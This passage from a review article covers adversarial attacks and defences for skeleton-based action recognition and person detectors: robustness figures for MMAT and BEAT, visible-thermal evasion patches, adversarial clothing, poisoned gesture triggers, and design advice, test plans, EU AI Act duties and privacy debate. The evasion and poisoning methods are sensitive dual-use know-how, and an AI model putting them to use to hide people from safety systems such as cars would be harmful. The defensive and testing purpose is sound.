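| FR-Head | 93.4% / 4.9% | 93.0% / 76.3% | 93.2% / 75.9% |

MMAT's main advantage over TRADES was accuracy, and it was clearly more robust than TRADES only for SGN. Compared with ordinary training, MMAT's effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.6 percentage points to a gain of 3.8, so the claim that it avoids a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is reasonable for this collection.

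The BASAR version raised ST-GCN's accuracy to 91.2%, but its robustness results are harder to interpret. Its reported robustness was 47.5% after 50 steps of SMART and 92.6% after 200. A longer attack should lower robustness, so these figures may be attack success rates printed in the wrong column. If so, this version gave little protection against the 200-step attack.

Diao and colleagues also tested MMAT with an adaptive attack, EOT-SMART, which averages the model's gradients over randomly varied movements. EOT-SMART reduced robustness by at most two percentage points more than SMART did. A form of BASAR had to alter skeletons much more when ST-GCN used MMAT, with the average error in bone length rising from 0.7% to 48%, so the altered skeletons would probably look wrong to an observer.

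These tests used only the clean HDM05 recordings, so they do not show how well MMAT would protect a system that gets its skeletons from an ordinary camera.

### BEAT and the attack that bypassed it

BEAT, the defence by Wang, Diao and colleagues, is designed for models that are already trained. It leaves the original model unchanged and adds five small networks that adjust its scores. If g(x) is the original model's list of scores for a movement x and f_i is one of the added networks, the final probabilities are

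p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σ_i softmax(g(x) + f_i(g(x))),

where N is the number of added networks and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The method is Bayesian because it averages over several plausible models instead of relying on one. During training, it also considers a whole distribution of altered movements, giving more weight to those whose bone lengths, positions, speeds and accelerations stay close to the original.

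The defence BEAT reduced the success rate of the SMART and CIASA attacks from 90–100% to 20–86% across four models and three datasets. It changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.6 percentage points. Adding more networks gave more protection but required more computation. Against the SGN model on the NTU60 dataset, SMART succeeded in 96% of cases with one network, 40% with five and 27% with seven. The adaptive attack EOT-SMART succeeded more often than SMART by at most 3.5 percentage points.

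Cao and colleagues later tested BEAT against ISAAC-K, an attack that uses only the model's labels to search for small changes to selected joints. It succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases with or without the defence, across six models and two collections. With the defence, the attack usually needed only slightly more queries. The largest increase, for one model, was from 43 to 91, which would hardly stop an attacker who can query the system freely.

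One possible explanation is that BEAT mainly obstructs attacks that follow gradients. Wang and colleagues show that the average gradient approaches zero as they add networks, and present this as a source of robustness. Their adaptive attack still used gradients, whereas ISAAC-K does not use the defended model's gradients. BASAR, which also needs only labels, had to change movements more against BEAT, but often only modestly more. Cao and colleagues instead suggest that BEAT and BASAR both focus on how noticeable a change is rather than on how efficiently an attacker can find it.

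ISAAC-K was also allowed to make large changes, shifting coordinates by up to 0.4, apparently on a scale where the data's full range is 1. A test with a tighter limit might show more benefit from BEAT.

Cao and colleagues proposed adversarial training on their own attacks and tested four versions of it with the model ST-GCN++. Training on movements from the ISAAC-K attack reduced that attack's success rate from 98% to 90% and raised the average number of queries from 30 to 38. The largest reduction, from 98% to 86%, came from training on movements in which they had replaced the legs with seated ones and then altered all the joints.

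The researchers ran each attack again on the retrained model, so the attack could adjust to the defence. Each model faced only the type of attack it had trained on, which favoured the defence, but the two strongest attacks still succeeded in at least 86% of cases. They do not report the retrained models' accuracy on ordinary movements.

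## How should a system that watches people be designed in the light of this evidence?

Defences inside the models still fail against many attackers who adapt, so designers also have to plan for when a model misreads a person. A good plan depends on how much harm the error would do and whether the person in view is causing it.

The consequences of a detection error depend on where the system is used. If a pattern or an unusual posture makes a detector lose someone for ten seconds near a warehouse fence at night, that person may well be the attacker. In a care home, they may be lying on the floor and not trying to deceive anyone. A car has only a second or two to react, but if it brakes hard when nobody is there, the vehicle behind may hit it. A robot that loses its operator can usually stop, so its more dangerous error is acting on a command that nobody gave.

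| System | Most costly error | Response to a doubtful output | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder alarm | No person detected | A guard checks the live image | A few minutes of the guard's time |
| Fall detector | A fall labelled "sitting", or no person detected | A voice asks if the person is all right, then staff come | Disturbance, and staff may start to ignore alarms |
| Car | A pedestrian missed | The car slows early and relies on another sensor | A possible collision from behind |
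| Gesture-controlled robot | A false command to move | The robot stays still | Lost time |

### Two cameras and one patch

Many designers would start by adding a second sensor of another kind. Suppose an ordinary camera and a thermal camera each miss a person 30% of the time, and the alarm sounds if either detects someone. If the misses are independent, both cameras miss the person only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time. More generally, if the miss rates are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between the misses is ρ, then

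P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each camera fails 30% of the time, both fail together 9% of the time when ρ = 0 and 30% of the time when ρ = 1, in which case the second camera adds nothing. Darkness keeps the correlation low because it affects only the ordinary camera, while a cupboard in front of the person raises it by affecting both.

An attacker can also aim at both cameras. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World*, cut patches from aerogel, an insulating material that looks white to an ordinary camera and blocks body heat from a thermal one. A printed pattern would not show up in the thermal image, so they optimised only the outline of each patch. Their software tried many outlines and favoured those with a high value of

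J = exp(λ·min(d_vis, d_inf)).

Here d_vis and d_inf measure how far the patch has pushed each detector's confidence down towards the threshold for reporting a person, and λ is a constant. Because the formula uses the smaller of the two, an outline isn't rated any better for fooling one detector more thoroughly while the other still finds the person. In digital tests with YOLOv3, both detectors missed the person in 73.3% of cases. The rate was 50.8% when the software added the two terms instead. Simple shapes such as circles and squares averaged 5.2%.

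In the physical test, the patches succeeded in 73.5% of frames from the front at 4 metres. The rate was 61.5% when the person sat, 57% outdoors and 46.5% at an angle of 30 degrees. Each setting had only about 200 frames from a 20-second video, so the results are weak evidence of how well the patches would work on other people.

If both detectors missed the person in 73.5% of frames, each must have missed them at least that often. The 9% estimate is too low because it assumed that each camera's miss rate would stay at 30% under attack, and the patch raised both rates. It would be too low even if the detectors' misses were independent, since two independent detectors that each miss 86% of the time would both miss the person in about 74% of frames.

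The patch did much worse in a later test by rival designers. *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* reports that the patch succeeded 21% to 33% of the time against newer detectors, at all angles and a wider range of distances. The detectors missed people in ordinary clothes 9% to 20% of the time. The paper's own outfit, which combines printed cloth with squares of aluminium film, had an average success rate of 71%.

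That outfit fooled models that combine the two images (74% to 79%) more often than separate visible and thermal detectors (61% and 64%). The separate detectors were also newer, so the design may not explain the difference. If an alarm sounded when either detector found a person, the wearer would escape in between 26% and 61% of images, depending on how much the misses overlapped. In digital tests, patterns optimised only against combined models fooled the separate detectors in at most 1% of cases, but a pattern optimised against both types fooled them in 96%. Keeping the detectors separate may therefore stop an attacker who has not planned for it.

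### Sensors that depend on each other

A second sensor may contribute less than expected if the software relies mainly on the first. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five models that combine camera images with radar. Strong motion blur in the camera images lowered one object detector's average precision from 47.3 to 36.1, even though the radar data were intact. In a separate test, removing 70% of the radar points lowered average precision only from 57.5 to 55.9.

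Detectors that combine camera and radar commonly propose objects from the camera image first and keep only the radar points that match a proposal. If the camera misses a pedestrian, the detector may discard even a strong radar reflection from that person. The researchers' tests used stored data and blur rather than patterned clothing, but the design problem would be the same.

In *Safety Interventions against Adversarial Patches in an Open-Source Driver Assistance System*, Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2025) measured the value of an independent sensor more directly. In simulation, they made the driver assistance software OpenPilot overestimate the distance to the car ahead, as a patch on that car might. Without safeguards, every run ended in an accident. Emergency braking prevented 19% of the accidents when it used the same corrupted distance and 100% when it used a separate, uncorrupted source.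 The test involved cars rather than pedestrians, and the researchers assumed the attack could not affect the second source.

A system that adds other sensors to its camera may still be open to attack. According to *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), researchers used a 3D-printed object to fool a camera and a laser scanner at the same time in 2021, and a 2024 study attacked a camera, laser scanner and radar with a single object. An event camera, which records changes in brightness instead of full images, is not enough by itself either. *Adversarial Attacks on Event-Based Pedestrian Detectors* (2025) describes clothing that hid a pedestrian outdoors from a detector that used one.

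Still, attacking several sensors takes more work, and their readings may then conflict. A system can treat that conflict as a reason to check. Han and colleagues include such cross-checking among the defences for radio sensing. They also note that an attacker can jam a radio sensor, so a system should report a lost signal as a fault, not as an empty room. Few researchers have tested such checks. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 48 studies of attacks on the sensors of self-driving cars and found a lack of defences that compare sensors, and limited real-world testing.

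### More viewpoints and a longer memory

A second camera of the same kind can help if it records the person from a different side. The aerogel patch lost more than a third of its effect at a viewing angle of 30 degrees. But clothing with a pattern on every side is designed to work from any direction, so two cameras running the same detector should not count as independent.

Memory is useful because few attacks work at every moment. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published methods of hiding traffic signs from four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of attack, sign and car, 28 had no effect, and the other two worked reliably. A likely reason is that the cars keep a detected sign and its location in memory until they have passed it, so an attacker has to hide the sign at every moment when the car might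 detect it.

The same memory helps an attacker who wants the car to register a false sign, because the car only has to detect it once. Suppose the car has ten independent chances to detect a sign. An attack that hides a real sign 80% of the time will hide it on all ten chances with probability 0.8¹⁰ = 11%, while a fake sign that works 20% of the time will be detected at least once with probability 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%.

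An indoor system could use a similar rule for people, although they move and signs don't. If someone disappears from the output in the middle of a room, the software could keep them on record until a camera detects them leaving through a door. This would suit a fall detector, because the person usually walks in normally. It would not catch an intruder who arrived wearing an effective pattern. For gestures, the fake-sign calculation suggests that a robot should not act on a single detection.

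An attacker can also target the whole system rather than the detector alone. In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested five attacks that hid a stop sign from older detectors in up to 71% of cases. None of them made the car run the sign in a driving simulator, because the software detected and tracked the sign before the car had to brake. When they redesigned the attack around braking distances and the apparent size of the sign, the rate of violations rose by around 70%.

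Pedestrians can make an attack last longer by moving with the car. In *Dynamic Deception* (2026), Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues disguised a stop-sign pattern as a red flower and put it on the shirts of simulated pedestrians. A single pedestrian never stopped the car in 10 runs. Two pedestrians standing still, each wearing half the pattern, also failed to stop it, but when they walked alongside the car, it stopped in up to half the runs. The two halves lined up only from the car camera's position, so a second camera might have defeated this attack.

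### Responding to doubt

When a person disappears or a label changes abruptly, a system should switch to whichever response does least harm if the output is wrong. The robot should stop, and the care home should ask the person. A car has no response that is always safe, but it can slow down before it has to brake hard. Zhou and colleagues recommend that driving systems estimate how reliable each sensor currently is and reduce their functions gradually when one fails. They based this advice on their results but did not test it.

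Gesture systems can handle commands according to their risk. A robot could obey "stop" at once but require confirmation before it starts a blade or lifts a load. A second gesture from the same sensor would be weak confirmation, because a radio attack or planted trigger that produced the first command might also produce the second. A button or physical key is better. The braking experiment supports this, since a safeguard that used the corrupted data prevented few accidents.

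Human review is only useful if the reviewer has enough time and sees the right images. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a driver who reacted in one second prevented 53% of the accidents caused by false distances, compared with 40% for a driver who took 2.5 seconds. A guard or care worker has more time to react than a driver. Reviewers should check the clips that the software flags, a random sample of the rest, and any clips in which two sensors disagreed.

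Safeguards can also interfere with each other. When Chen and colleagues attacked steering and distance together, the driver alone prevented 69% of accidents, but the driver, automatic braking and a limit on unsafe control commands together prevented only 50% to 52%. The researchers attribute the drop to the braking overriding the driver. Their results suggest that the limit on commands was responsible, because the driver and the limit without the braking prevented only 38%, and adding the braking raised that figure. In either case, testing each safeguard separately would not have revealed the problem.

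### Keeping triggers out of the training data

None of these measures removes a backdoor. The most direct protection is to control the training data. A developer should know who recorded and labelled each sequence, limit the share that any one contributor supplies, and have someone else check the labels. Cryptographic checksums can reveal whether anyone has changed the files since then. The developer also needs a set of recordings made under its own supervision, because the more effective methods for removing backdoors depend on clean data.

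Inspecting a random sample can reveal altered sequences if the inspector is able to recognise them. When a share p of the data is altered, a sample of n sequences contains at least one altered sequence with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If 2% of the training examples are poisoned, which was enough to plant a gesture trigger in a skeleton model, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The backdoor in the pose estimator needed only 0.08% of the images, so an inspector would need a sample of about 3,750 for the same chance. The inspector would probably notice changed labels. If the attacker left the labels unchanged, the inspector could look for movements that are unusually common within one class.

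A developer who buys a trained model needs the same information from the supplier, because retraining on trusted data does not reliably remove a backdoor.

### A test plan

Developers can begin in simulation, where they can vary clothing and position cheaply and nobody gets hurt. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of how companies test driving systems, recommends putting optimised patterns on the clothes of simulated pedestrians, with realistic colours and deformation. Practitioners were more doubtful about attacks that alter individual pixels, because it was unclear whether a real sensor would ever record such changes. The later tests should use the complete system, with its own cameras and alarm settings:

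1. Record people of different builds as they stand, crouch, crawl, lie down and carry things, at every distance and angle the system has to cover. Include people who use wheelchairs or walking frames.
2. Repeat the recordings with strongly patterned clothes. Compare optimised patterns with random ones of the same size.
3. Ask people to get past the system in any way they like, as the Marines did, and let them learn from failed attempts.
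4. Give a separate team full knowledge of the system and have them design adaptive attacks, including at least one that works without gradients. If the system uses two sensors, the team should attack both at once.
5. Report results for each person and each complete walk: whether the alarm sounded, how long it took, and how long the longest gap in the track was. Give the number of false alarms per day alongside these figures.
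6. Repeat the main tests after every change to the model, camera or settings.

For a fall detector, the third step should also include harmless activities that resemble falls, such as lying down on a sofa or kneeling to clean. A gesture system needs long recordings in which nobody gives a command, to show how often it acts by accident.

The test needs enough people to support a conclusion. If 10 people try to evade a system and all of them fail, the true rate of successful evasion could plausibly be as high as 31%. If 100 people try and all fail, that limit falls to about 4%. These limits apply only to people with similar skill and knowledge, so a good result from untrained volunteers does not show that the system would stop an expert.

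### What standards and law require

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide by Vassilev and colleagues provides a common vocabulary for such tests. It classifies attacks by the stage of learning they target and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Patterned clothing is an evasion attack, which changes the input to a trained model, while a planted gesture is a poisoning attack, which changes how the model is trained. The guide also distinguishes attacks that cause a chosen error from those that make a system unusable, such as radio interference that disrupts recognition of every gesture. It is voluntary and does not set a pass mark.

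Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. They must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup and fail-safe plans. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against poisoned training data, tampered pretrained components and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The article does not set a maximum attack success rate.

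An amendment has postponed these duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

The Act's high-risk rules will not cover every system in this field. A camera that only detects whether a person is present does not identify anyone, so an ordinary intruder alarm may not be high-risk. A fall detector might be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an outside safety assessment. The Act leaves cars largely to separate vehicle-safety law. Developers should check how each product is classified, and may still want to use Article 15 as a checklist for products that are not high-risk.

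### Security failure or protection of privacy?

Operators see a security failure when a person evades detection. Nguyen and colleagues share this view, calling physical attacks a severe threat to surveillance systems, which protect property from unauthorised access. Yet the attacks in their survey include a mask of the artist Leo Selvaggio's face, from his project URME Surveillance, and a scarf by the design studio Hyphen-Labs that confuses face detection, as well as the masks that armed robbers wear.

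Designers such as Simon Weckert, who made the Berlin shirt, see the surveillance as the problem. People in a station cannot refuse to be on camera, and they may have no way to find out how the software classifies them. A garment gives them some control without requiring access to the system. Operators can reply that a burglar could wear the same pattern, and that a warehouse owner has a legitimate reason to detect people at night. Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on who runs the camera, where it is and what happens to the people it flags.

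Why someone wears adversarial clothing matters less when the system protects them. Someone who dresses to avoid police cameras still wants cars to detect them, but a pattern that suppresses person detection might prevent that. Even ordinary clothes that blend into the background can make a driving system miss a pedestrian, according to *From Research to Practice*. Car makers therefore have to treat adversarial clothing as a safety problem whatever they think of surveillance, and people who sell it should warn buyers about the risk.

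The dispute also affects what researchers publish. Operators would want researchers who find a weakness to tell the manufacturer first and allow time for a repair, as is common with software flaws. Someone trying to protect the public from surveillance, such as Bill Swearingen, has a reason not to tell the manufacturer, because a repair would make the garment useless. Academic practice varies. The team that designed the visible-thermal clothing released its code, while the team that tested commercial cars did not name the four brands.

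Complete secrecy would leave buyers and the public unable to judge claims about a system. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to publish the method, test conditions and failure rates, but give the manufacturer any ready-to-print pattern that works on its product some time before others receive it. This early notice would not work for a police system whose manufacturer is secret, as in Berlin, because an outside researcher would not know whom to tell.
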